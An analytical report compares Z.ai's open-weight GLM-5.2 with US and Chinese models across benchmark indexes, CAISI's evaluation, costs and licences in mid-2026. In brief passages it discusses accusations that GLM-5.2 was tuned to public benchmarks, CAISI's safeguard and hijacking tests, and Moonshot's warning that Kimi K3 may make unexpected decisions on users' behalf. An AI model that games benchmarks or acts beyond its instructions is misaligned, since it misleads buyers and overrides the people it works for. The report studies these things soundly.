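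GLM-5.2 was much further behind on factual knowledge. On the AA-Omniscience Index, which deducts wrong answers from correct ones, Fable 5 scored 40 and GLM-5.2 scored 4. Fable 5 must therefore have answered at least 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 25.1% for GLM-5.2. The effect on the Intelligence Index depends on how often Fable 5 answered correctly and how often it declined to answer. If its accuracy was between 40% and 65%, the two AA-Omniscience results gave it a lead of 1.5 to 2.4 points.

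Z.ai may find this part of the gap hard to close with more training on agentic tasks. Artificial Analysis has observed that larger open-weight models tend to be more accurate on AA-Omniscience, and suggested that Fable 5 could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. GLM-5.2 is no larger than GLM-5.1 and hardly improved on it in this benchmark. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which GLM-5.2 beat by five points overall, scored 33 on the AA-Omniscience Index.

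The four-point gap to GPT-5.5 has a different source. The two models were level on GDPval-AA v2 and apparently on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which together make up 36% of the index. GPT-5.5 led by 27% to 21% on CritPt, which accounts for 0.4 points. Humanity's Last Exam can account for at most about 0.7, because GPT-5.5 scored no higher on it than Opus 4.8, which had at most about 46%. That leaves roughly three points for τ³-Banking, AA-Omniscience, SciCode, AA-LCR and GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond can account for at most 0.6 of those, the amount a perfect score would have added to GLM-5.2's total.

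Claims that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.5 are therefore true of the two largest components of the index, but not of the index as a whole.

### The lag in months

The gap can also be measured by how long before GLM-5.2 a US model had reached the same level. Artificial Analysis did not include version 4.1 scores for older US models in its June announcements, so the answer is a range. Nine models with scores on both versions scored five to 12 points lower on version 4.1, so the missing scores in the table are estimated by subtracting five to 12 points from the version 4.0 scores.

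| Model | Release in 2026 | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Months before GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 53 | 41 to 48 (estimate) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 56.8 | 45 to 52 (estimate) | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 57.3 | 45 to 52 (estimate) | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 60.2 | 55 | 1.8 |

The release dates for the Claude models and the two OpenAI models come from the research organisation Epoch AI. The OpenAI dates are those of the models' Pro versions. The decimal scores come from MEO Advisors.

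GPT-5.5 was clearly above 51 when it came out in late April, so GLM-5.2 was at least 1.8 months behind. The lag was almost certainly less than 4.3 months, because Claude Opus 4.6 would have reached 51 only if it lost no more than two points in the change of versions, and each of the nine models lost at least five.

The lag was closer to either two months or three and a half, depending on how many points GPT-5.4 would have lost between versions of the index. The three Anthropic and OpenAI models with scores on both versions each lost about five points. If GPT-5.4 did too, it would have scored just under 52, and the lag would be 3.4 months. A five-point loss seems somewhat more likely than a larger one, but the estimated score is only about one point above GLM-5.2's, so a slightly larger loss would shorten the lag to two months.

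The lag also varies by type of work. On GDPval-AA v2, GLM-5.2 matched a model that was less than two months old. On CritPt, its score of 21% falls between GPT-5.2's 11.5% in January and GPT-5.5's 27% in April. On factual knowledge, it was still far below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had been available since early April at the latest, so the lag there was already more than two months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, estimated the overall lag separately, using a different set of tests.

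### What a buyer saved and gave up

GLM-5.2 was much cheaper to run than any of the three models ahead of it.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Multiple of GLM-5.2's cost | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 51 | $0.46 | 1 | About 6.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 55 | $0.99 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 56 | $1.78 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 | 7.1 | Not stated |

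*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* said that developers could get capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. This is right for Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 cost almost half as much as GPT-5.5.

Most of the saving comes from GLM-5.2's lower price per token. Opus 4.8 costs $25 per million output tokens, half as much as Fable 5 and almost six times as much as GLM-5.2. At that price, the 43,000 output tokens that Artificial Analysis measured for GLM-5.2 would have cost about $1.08 per task instead of 19 cents. That 89-cent difference is two thirds of the gap in cost per task between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8.

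GLM-5.2 took about as long as Opus 4.8 to generate the text for an average task, while GPT-5.5 took little more than half as long. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took only 1.6 minutes, so some users may have preferred it for work where speed mattered more than a five-point difference on the index.

Whether the more expensive models were worth their price depends on how much a failure costs the buyer. As a rough estimate, if each index point meant one more success per hundred tasks, GPT-5.5 would succeed four more times per hundred than GLM-5.2. It cost 53 cents more per task, so it would be worth the extra money if a failure cost more than about $13. The threshold would be about $26 for Opus 4.8 and $31 for Fable 5. An hour of a professional's time usually costs more than any of these amounts, so GLM-5.2 would be the better choice mainly where mistakes cost the buyer little or are easy to catch.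 But index points are not success rates, and the difference on a buyer's own tasks could be much larger or smaller.

The difference was larger on very hard tasks. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a later and more difficult edition of the command-line test, Terminal-Bench lists Fable 5 at 33.8%, Opus 4.8 at 21.1% and GLM-5.2 at 5.1%, all with Claude Code as the harness. Opus 4.8 solved about four times as many tasks as GLM-5.2, although the two were only four percentage points apart in Z.ai's figures for version 2.1. The new edition has only 74 tasks, but a difference of 16 percentage points is too large to be mainly chance. The Intelligence Index probably understated how much worse GLM-5.2 was at the hardest agentic work, because many tasks in version 2.1 had become easy for all the leading models.

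Claude Code is Anthropic's software, so using it may have favoured the Claude models. However, Z.ai reported a slightly higher score for GLM-5.2 with Claude Code than with Terminus 2 on version 2.1, so the harness is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Open-weight models also have some advantages that the index does not measure. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions. A company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers does not have to share its data with the developer. It also would not lose access overnight, as Fable 5's customers did on 12 June, though it would have to pay for the servers and maintain them.

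## June and July 2026: what other tests of GLM-5.2 found

Most outside testers agreed with Artificial Analysis that GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model of June 2026, but they disagreed about how far it was behind the US models. Some well-known users considered it level with the best models on sale, while the US government's testing centre found it most similar to a model from December 2025.

### The claim of parity

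David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI czar, made the best-known version of the claim on the All-In podcast in late June. He called GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", according to AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). More precisely, he put it "just a tick below" Claude Opus 4.8 and "right up there with" GPT-5.5.

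The phrase "currently available" excludes Claude Fable 5, which was still suspended. Sacks was also arguing about policy, and added that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down". The Next Web (2026) pointed out that only weeks earlier he had estimated the US lead at six to nine months.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, wrote that GLM-5.2 was at least as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Teortaxes, a blogger who follows Chinese AI, considered it about equal to the older Opus 4.7 on almost all text-only tasks. Taking into account that it can't process images, he put the Chinese models about seven months behind, according to *网友提问“中国大模型何时达到Fable级别？* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Elon Musk replied in the same discussion that it is easier to catch up on benchmarks than in real usefulness.

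The timing probably helped. Lambert (2026) suggested in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that Z.ai had released the model on a Saturday to take advantage of developers' anger at Anthropic.

Sacks's description fits the Intelligence Index fairly well, since GLM-5.2 scored five points below Opus 4.8 and four below GPT-5.5. It fits the FrontierSWE results even better, with GLM-5.2 less than a point behind Opus 4.8 and slightly ahead of GPT-5.5.

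GLM-5.2 had a rating of 1593 on Code Arena, ahead of every version of Opus 4 and GPT-5.5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. People on this site compare websites and web applications built by different models and vote for the better one. Only Fable 5 was rated higher, at 1654. Under the standard Elo formula, Fable 5 should win about 59% of comparisons with GLM-5.2. Willison was surprised that a model without image input could do so well at visual design. Sacks cited this ranking in July, when another Chinese model, Kimi K3, topped it, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

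But Code Arena covers only web development. In the same organisation's other rankings, GLM-5.2 was 10th as an agent and 25th in text conversations. Those rankings list some models more than once, at different settings, which pushes GLM-5.2 down, but it was still clearly behind the US leaders in conversation.

Security researchers told *The Wall Street Journal* that GLM-5.2 could match the latest US models at finding security bugs, according to a report quoted in *Another Open Source AI Debate* (Coogan, 2026).

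### CAISI's assessment

The most thorough outside evaluation is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it later. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that it was similar to GPT-5.2 in overall capability.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It chose the smaller version, with one byte per parameter, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. CAISI also used Z.ai's recommended settings, including maximum thinking. To check for mistakes in this set-up, it repeated two tests that Z.ai had run, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, and reproduced the company's results.

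The table shows CAISI's software, science and mathematics results as percentages, with standard errors for the two software tests. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model with restricted access.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
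| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. Hidden tests then check whether the new program behaves like the old one. SWE-bench Verified is public and consists of 489 real problems from 12 software projects. CAISI used only the olympiad questions from FrontierScience, which cover physics, chemistry and biology. The last three rows cover sets of 30, 55 and 58 problems from advanced high-school mathematics.

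All the models scored at least 95% in mathematics, so these results are little help in judging which model is better. GLM-5.2 even beat Mythos Preview on one set. The prompt affected the scores more than the choice of model did. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

The software tests show a much clearer difference between the models. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored significantly lower than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test. This is strong evidence against the parity claim, at least for programming.

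CAISI's results also raise doubts about the size of GLM-5.2's lead over other open-weight models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within 2.1 percentage points of each other on all seven tests in the table, and DeepSeek did better on two. Chance could explain any of these differences. The evidence for GLM-5.2's first place therefore probably comes mainly from the cybersecurity tests and older tests that CAISI also counts.

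GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Intelligence Index. This is compatible with CAISI's finding, because most of that lead came from professional work and from declining to answer instead of guessing, neither of which CAISI tests.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at cybersecurity, and that it was similar to Opus 4.6 but weaker than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did, but it seemed harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

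### How CAISI combines its tests

CAISI uses item response theory, a method developed for grading exams. Each AI model has an ability *θ* and each question has a difficulty *δ*. The method assumes that the model solves the question with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, here from 15 tests and 35 models. The models do not all have to take the same questions, and one that solves half of a hard set can be rated above one that solves most of an easy set.

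On the scale CAISI publishes, if one model has an even chance on some question, a model 400 points better has a 91% chance.

Artificial Analysis chooses a weight for each test, but this method doesn't require one. If two models take the same questions, their estimated abilities depend only on how many each one solves. Longer tests therefore count for more, unless the evaluator corrects for length. SWE-bench Verified has about 16 times as many problems as the smallest mathematics set. PortBench is probably much shorter than SWE-bench Verified, because its standard errors are larger, so GLM-5.2's poor result on it may have had little effect on the overall estimate.

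The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every field. This assumption fits GLM-5.2 poorly, because the model was level with Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science questions but 19 percentage points behind it on PortBench. "Similar to GPT-5.2" describes an average, so a programmer and a chemist might each find GLM-5.2 better or worse than GPT-5.2 for their own work.

GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2. It was second among the 151 models in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* at the time, so GLM-5.2 is being compared with a model that was then close to the best. Epoch AI found, using its own index, that Chinese models before GLM-5.2 had trailed US ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. If a six-month lag on CAISI's scale is roughly equivalent to one on Epoch AI's, GLM-5.2 was only slightly closer to the US models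 than earlier leading Chinese models had usually been.

### Puzzles and unusual problems

GLM-5.2 did much worse on ARC-AGI, a well-known test of abstract reasoning that uses puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no factual knowledge, and each has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles helps little.

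GLM-5.2 scored 77.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 22.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 86.2% and 52.9% for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort. CAISI considered the two models similar overall, but GLM-5.2 solved fewer than half as many of the harder puzzles. The puzzles are visual, but models receive the grids as text, so GLM-5.2's lack of image input does not explain the result.

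WeirdML, a test by the researcher Håvard Ihle, gave a more favourable result. Models have to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems and can improve them after seeing how earlier attempts did. GLM-5.2 scored 70.1% at max effort and ranked 16th overall, behind various settings of GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, Fable 5 and a few Gemini models. Ihle called it the clear best open-weight model and said that the GLM series was improving faster than he had expected. GLM-5.2 was therefore first among open-weight models, as on the index, but further from the top overall.

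One user's test is even less likely to have influenced Z.ai's training. He asks models to write a working JavaScript engine in C and checks it against more than 90,000 tests. GLM-5.2 ranked 12th overall and was by far the best open-weight model. He found that it wrote good code but lost track of priorities when the task became extremely long. Howard praised how well the model handled long contexts. They may both be right, since finding a fact in a long document is easier than managing a long project.

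### The charge of tuning to public tests

In the week after the release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected results and users' opinions in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*. He thought the scores looked "somewhat benchmaxxed, but not excessively" (benchmaxxing means tuning a model to do well on benchmarks rather than in real use). He noticed that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.7 on the traditional tests that developers target, but weaker on tests that are harder to target.

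Some users made the accusation more strongly. One of them, typebulb, compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 on a series of programming jobs. He found it excellent at puzzle-like challenges but poor at real ones, where it lacked common sense and failed to follow basic instructions. He said it cost him more than Opus 4.8 when he counted his own time. Another user called the model "benchmaxxed" after a single conversation.

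Other users had the opposite experience. Michał Wadas gave GLM-5.2 a server configuration problem that Opus 4.8 had failed to solve the day before. GLM-5.2 solved it in two hours for $7.32, but it had an advantage: it had access to Opus 4.8's failed attempt in the project's history and ruled out that approach. These are all single cases from people who chose to report them, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

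GLM-5.2's third place on AA-Briefcase, the best result of any open-weight model, is stronger evidence because the tasks are private.

The result is most useful when compared with GDPval-AA v2, which tests similar work with public tasks. If GLM-5.2 got its rating there because it had already seen the tasks, it should have done worse on the private test.

| Model | Lead over GLM-5.2 on GDPval-AA v2 (public tasks) | Lead over GLM-5.2 on AA-Briefcase (private tasks) |
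|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 294 rating points | 321 rating points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 114 rating points | 90 rating points |

GLM-5.2 lost a little ground to Fable 5 and gained a little on Opus 4.8. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Memorised tasks are therefore unlikely to explain much of its score on GDPval-AA v2, the largest component of the index.

GLM-5.2 also roughly matched Opus 4.8 on CritPt, whose answers are withheld. That was the result that most impressed Teortaxes.

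GLM-5.2 did much worse on PortBench, a private test, than on the public SWE-bench Verified. That drop alone is not good evidence for the accusation, because PortBench was also harder for the other models, so comparing the models' odds of success is more useful. Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times on the private one, but GPT-5.5 also did far better than Opus 4.8 on PortBench, so it may simply be unusually good at that kind of task. These rough ratios don't show that GLM-5.2 had an advantage on public tests that Opus 4.8 lacked.

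None of this rules out a milder form of tuning, in which a developer trains a model heavily on tasks that resemble the tests. Both AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA v2 test models on producing office documents, so a model trained on many such documents would do well on both. That is a real ability for a buyer who needs office documents, but GLM-5.2's weak result on ARC-AGI-2 is a good reason not to treat the score as a measure of general intelligence.

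Mowshowitz had another explanation for the uneven results. GLM-5.2 often said it was Claude and had a similar style, so he believed Z.ai had trained it heavily on the output of Claude models, a technique called distillation. He argued that distilled models do well on common tasks and benchmarks but worse on rarer tasks. The evidence for distillation is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model can also pick up Claude's name and style from the many Claude conversations on the internet.

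Mowshowitz's own data include an exception to the pattern. GLM-5.2 had the second-highest score on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The test looks nothing like a traditional benchmark, and he could not explain the result.

### Why the results differ

One way to compare the evaluations is to ask which older US model each of them puts closest to GLM-5.2.

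| Evaluation | Closest older US model | Months between its release and GLM-5.2's |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's index | Slightly behind Claude Opus 4.7 | At least 2.0 |
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| LiveBench | Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 4.3 to 6.7 |
| CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |

The Intelligence Index row uses the version 4.1 scores listed on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. GPT-5.4 scored 51, the same as GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.7 scored 54. GLM-5.2 therefore ranks fifth instead of fourth if Opus 4.7, the older Opus model, is counted. Based on these scores, it appears to have lagged by about three and a half months on the index, not two. Mowshowitz estimated the lag at four to seven months, and he thought even that was generous in some ways because it ignored missing features such as vision.

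Vals AI's *GLM 5.2 is the new open-weight SOTA on the Vals Index* (2026) agrees most closely with the Intelligence Index. It also ranked GLM-5.2 first among open-weight models and fifth overall. Agentic work, which Z.ai had emphasised in training, is an important part of both indexes.

CAISI's overall estimate uses a different mix of tests. Of the 15, five cover science and knowledge, four cybersecurity, three software and three mathematics. None covers office work, on which GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.5 in the Intelligence Index. With such a test, GLM-5.2 would probably have scored closer to the newer US models.

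The testing conditions also differed. In its agentic software tests, CAISI stopped a model when it used up its token budget, whereas Artificial Analysis limits the number of steps. CAISI's budget on PortBench was 1 million tokens, with output counted in full and input at a reduced rate. A model that reasons at great length, as GLM-5.2 does, could run out sooner. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which CAISI attributes to differences in prompts, harness and budget.

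CAISI also switched off the filters around the US models to measure the models' full ability, though customers get them with the filters on. Removing the filters could widen the measured gap in fields where they often block requests, but it should matter little for rewriting a command-line program.

Two comparisons on PostTrainBench disagree about whether GLM-5.2 beats Opus 4.8. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* puts GLM-5.2 ahead, by 34.3% to 34.1%. Z.ai's own comparison gives GLM-5.2 the same score but lists Opus 4.8 at 37.2%. A 0.2-point lead can reverse with a new run or a different setting.

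The effort setting also affects price comparisons. These usually put GLM-5.2 at max effort against the US models at their highest settings, where the US models are most expensive. The software developer Theo, whom thezvi quotes, argued that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both cheaper and smarter than GLM-5.2 when set to medium effort. If that is right, buyers who could use the US models had little reason to choose GLM-5.2 for its price, and GLM-5.2's main advantage was that anyone could download and run it.

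## July 2026: new launches and the end of the lead

GLM-5.2 kept its score of 51 through July, but six new models matched or beat it between 8 and 16 July. Five of them were proprietary. The sixth, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, scored 57 and took the open-weight lead when Moonshot released its weights on 27 July.

### The launches of 8 to 16 July

The table lists the scores and costs that Artificial Analysis published on 17 July. GLM-5.2 started in fourth place, and the last column shows its rank after each launch.

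| Launch | Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per task | GLM-5.2's rank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Grok 4.5 (high) | SpaceXAI | 54 | $0.31 | 5th |
| By 10 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | OpenAI | 59 | $1.04 | 6th |
| By 10 July | GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | OpenAI | 55 | Not stated | 7th |
| By 10 July | GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | OpenAI | 51 | $0.21 | Joint 7th |
| By 10 July | Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | Meta | 51 | $0.26 | Joint 7th |
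| 16 July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 57 | $0.94 | Joint 8th |

GLM-5.2 ranks lower still if older models are included, because Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54. In a ranking of each company's best model, Z.ai fell from third to joint fifth with Meta. Claude Fable 5 stayed first with 60 points, but its lead shrank from four points to one.

GLM-5.2's index score stayed the same because Artificial Analysis freezes a model's GDPval-AA v2 rating when the model joins the index. On the live leaderboard, GLM-5.2's rating had fallen from 1524 to 1514 by 17 July. Without the freeze, that drop would have lowered its index score by only a tenth of a point.

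### The lost price advantage

In June, GLM-5.2 had the lowest cost per task of any model at its level. GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.1 undercut it in the second week of July. Both scored 51, at $0.21 and $0.26 per task, while Artificial Analysis now listed GLM-5.2 at $0.32. Grok 4.5 cost a cent less than GLM-5.2 and scored three points higher, so GLM-5.2 also lost its place on the Pareto frontier of score against cost.

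This weakened one of the main arguments for GLM-5.2. A buyer could now get a model with the same score from OpenAI for a third less, but could not run it themselves.

GLM-5.2's own cost had been $0.46 in June. Artificial Analysis did not explain the drop to $0.32, but the most likely reason is that it counted a different share of the input as cached. According to its methodology, it calculates costs from live measurements of how often a provider finds a model's input in its cache, not from the rate during the test run. That description dates from November and does not mention GLM-5.2.

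The numbers fit this explanation. On 15 July, Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) still gave GLM-5.2's output as 43,000 tokens per task, or about 19 cents at Z.ai's launch price. If Z.ai's prices had not changed, the input cost per task must have fallen from about 27 cents to 13. A rise in the share of cached input from, say, 50% to 88% would be enough.

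A share that high is realistic for agentic work. Moonshot reported in its launch post for Kimi K3 that, for coding work, more than 90% of the input to its own service was already in the cache.

Among other models, the cost of Claude Fable 5 fell from $3.25 to $2.75, that of Claude Opus 4.8 rose from $1.78 to $1.80, and that of GPT-5.5 stayed at $0.99. Measuring each model separately would produce this kind of pattern. GLM-5.2 had probably not become any more efficient, and a customer whose requests rarely repeat earlier text would not see the saving.

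### The standing on 20 July

According to a widely repeated claim, GLM-5.2 was still the leading open-weight model on 20 July, seven points ahead of its nearest rivals. Artificial Analysis's figures support this. In its 17 July article on Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis listed GLM-5.2 at 51 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44, the same scores as in June. MiniMax-M3 had also scored 44. Artificial Analysis wrote that Kimi K3 would lead the open-weight models once Moonshot released the weights, so it did not lead them yet.

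The claim needs the word "downloadable" to be clear, because many people already described Kimi K3 as open. It also leaves out Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which had no index score to compare on 20 July. Artificial Analysis's update log lists Qwen3.8 Max as a new evaluation only on 5 August. This is a simpler explanation for the omission than the usual one, which is that Qwen3.8's weights, like Kimi K3's, were not available.

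Thinking Machines, a US company that had previously released only research previews, published Inkling on 15 July. It scored 41, the highest of any American open-weight model but ten points behind GLM-5.2. The previous US leader, Nemotron 3 Ultra, was three points behind Inkling, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 17 behind. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher than Inkling.

Inkling has 975 billion parameters, more than GLM-5.2, but uses about the same number on each token, 41 billion. The largest known part of the gap between their index scores comes from professional work, where Inkling's GDPval-AA v2 rating of 1238 put it almost three index points behind GLM-5.2. The two were much closer on τ³-Banking, where Inkling scored 24% and GLM-5.2 27%.

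Inkling answered 40% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with 25.1% for GLM-5.2, but its hallucination rate was 63%, so the two results together gave it no advantage in the index. It also accepts images and audio, and it used only 25,000 output tokens per task. For an American organisation that could not use a Chinese model, Inkling was the best available choice by index score, though it performed considerably worse than the best Chinese model.

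### What Kimi K3 did better

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost four times as many as GLM-5.2. It selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimates that this amounts to 50 billion active parameters. Kimi K3 therefore needs far more memory than GLM-5.2 but uses perhaps only a quarter more parameters per token. The two models have the same context window, but only Kimi K3 accepts images.

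Its six-point lead over GLM-5.2 is too large to be mainly chance, but the published component scores explain only part of it.

| Component | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3's lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 25.1% | 46% | 1.7 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (at entry) | 1524 | 1668 | 1.4 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 71.9% | 49% | −0.9 |
| All other components | | | About 4 |
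| **Total** | **51** | **57** | **6** |

The gain in factual accuracy is consistent with Kimi K3's larger size, but the model also guessed more often. It wrongly answered about 28% of all AA-Omniscience questions, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements might still have preferred GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3 also did better on the private office tasks in AA-Briefcase, with a rating of 1547 compared with 1266 for GLM-5.2. Only Claude Fable 5 rated higher. For coding, Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3*, cites a score of 67.3 on the official DeepSWE leaderboard. Z.ai had reported 46.2 for GLM-5.2. The harnesses and the edition of the test may have differed, but probably not by enough to explain the 21-point gap.

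Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that the difference was noticeable in use. It also warned that the model could make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions were ambiguous. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate the model's reliability in real work.

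Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, almost three times as much as GLM-5.2, because Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, more than three times Z.ai's price. Among open-weight models, GLM-5.2 was still a sensible middle choice between Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost $0.04 per task and scored 44 points.

### 16 July or 27 July

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its apps and paid interface on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. When GLM-5.2's lead ends depends on whether Kimi K3 counts from its launch or from the release of its weights.

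GLM-5.2 led for 30 days, from 16 June to 16 July, if a model counts as open-weight once its developer promises to publish the weights. Some reports counted this way, including *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, which ranked Kimi K3 first among open models when its weights were only promised. The lead lasted 41 days, until 27 July, if people must be able to download the weights. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026) drew this distinction on 22 July, describing Kimi K3 as "an announced open-weight model rather than a released one", although it also called Kimi K3 the largest open-weight model to date.

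The later date is better. Until Moonshot released the weights, the public could use Kimi K3 only on the company's terms, as with any proprietary model, and Moonshot could still have decided not to release them. Artificial Analysis had also tested the model through Moonshot's own service, so outsiders could not yet check whether the published weights would perform equally well. Artificial Analysis had applied the same rule to MiniMax-M3 in June.

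The argument for dating the end of the lead to 16 July is that Moonshot kept its promise, so its announcement accurately described what buyers would soon be able to download. A company choosing a model in late July might reasonably have waited. But this argument relies on hindsight, since buyers could not yet know on 16 July that Moonshot would keep its promise.

GLM-5.2's lead of 41 days under the download rule was fairly long for 2026. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 had each led for about two weeks, though GLM-5 had led for 55 days and Kimi K2.6 had led or shared the lead for 53.

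GLM-5.2 would probably not have kept a clear lead much longer in any case. On 31 July, Artificial Analysis gave a new version of DeepSeek V4 Flash 50 points, ten more than its predecessor. The one-point difference between this version and GLM-5.2 is well within the margin of error.

### The release and the licence

Moonshot published the weights on the promised day. Less than two days earlier, Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) still showed a countdown for the model, with 230 people waiting. Yicai's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3模型权重、技术报告* (2026) reported the release late on 27 July, along with a technical report and some of the software Moonshot used for training. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) gives the same date.

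Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is only slightly more than the full version of GLM-5.2, although Kimi K3 has almost four times as many parameters. The difference is small because Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's parameters in about half a byte each instead of two bytes. Most organisations still cannot run the model, for which Moonshot recommends a system with at least 64 AI chips.

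Kimi K3 also came with more restrictions than GLM-5.2. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, describes the licence as a modified MIT licence, but the text that Moonshot AI published is called the "Kimi K3 License" and sets two conditions for large businesses:

- A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have total revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months.
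- A commercial product must prominently display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally, or to anyone who accesses it through Moonshot or one of its certified partners. Willison noted that the first condition was new and that the second resembled one in Kimi K2's licence. He credited Moonshot for calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source".

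The first condition affects the companies that could compete with Moonshot on price. Z.ai, for example, had revenue of roughly $100 million in 2025 and would need Moonshot's agreement to host Kimi K3, whereas Moonshot could host GLM-5.2 without asking anyone. On the day of the release, seven providers offered Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at the same price as Moonshot. Besides the licence, the matching prices may also reflect that the model is expensive to run and had only just come out.

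GLM-5.2 therefore probably remained the highest-scoring model that hosting companies above the revenue limit could download and sell without a special agreement. Kimi K3 was the stronger open-weight model from 27 July for everyone else who could afford to run it.

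## August to December 2026: newer models and harder versions of the index

After two months, Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, which scored 60 on the Intelligence Index in August, three points below the best US model. Artificial Analysis then made the index much harder, and by late October GLM-5.3 was 26 points behind the leader. GLM-5.2 has no score on the new version.

### GLM-5.3

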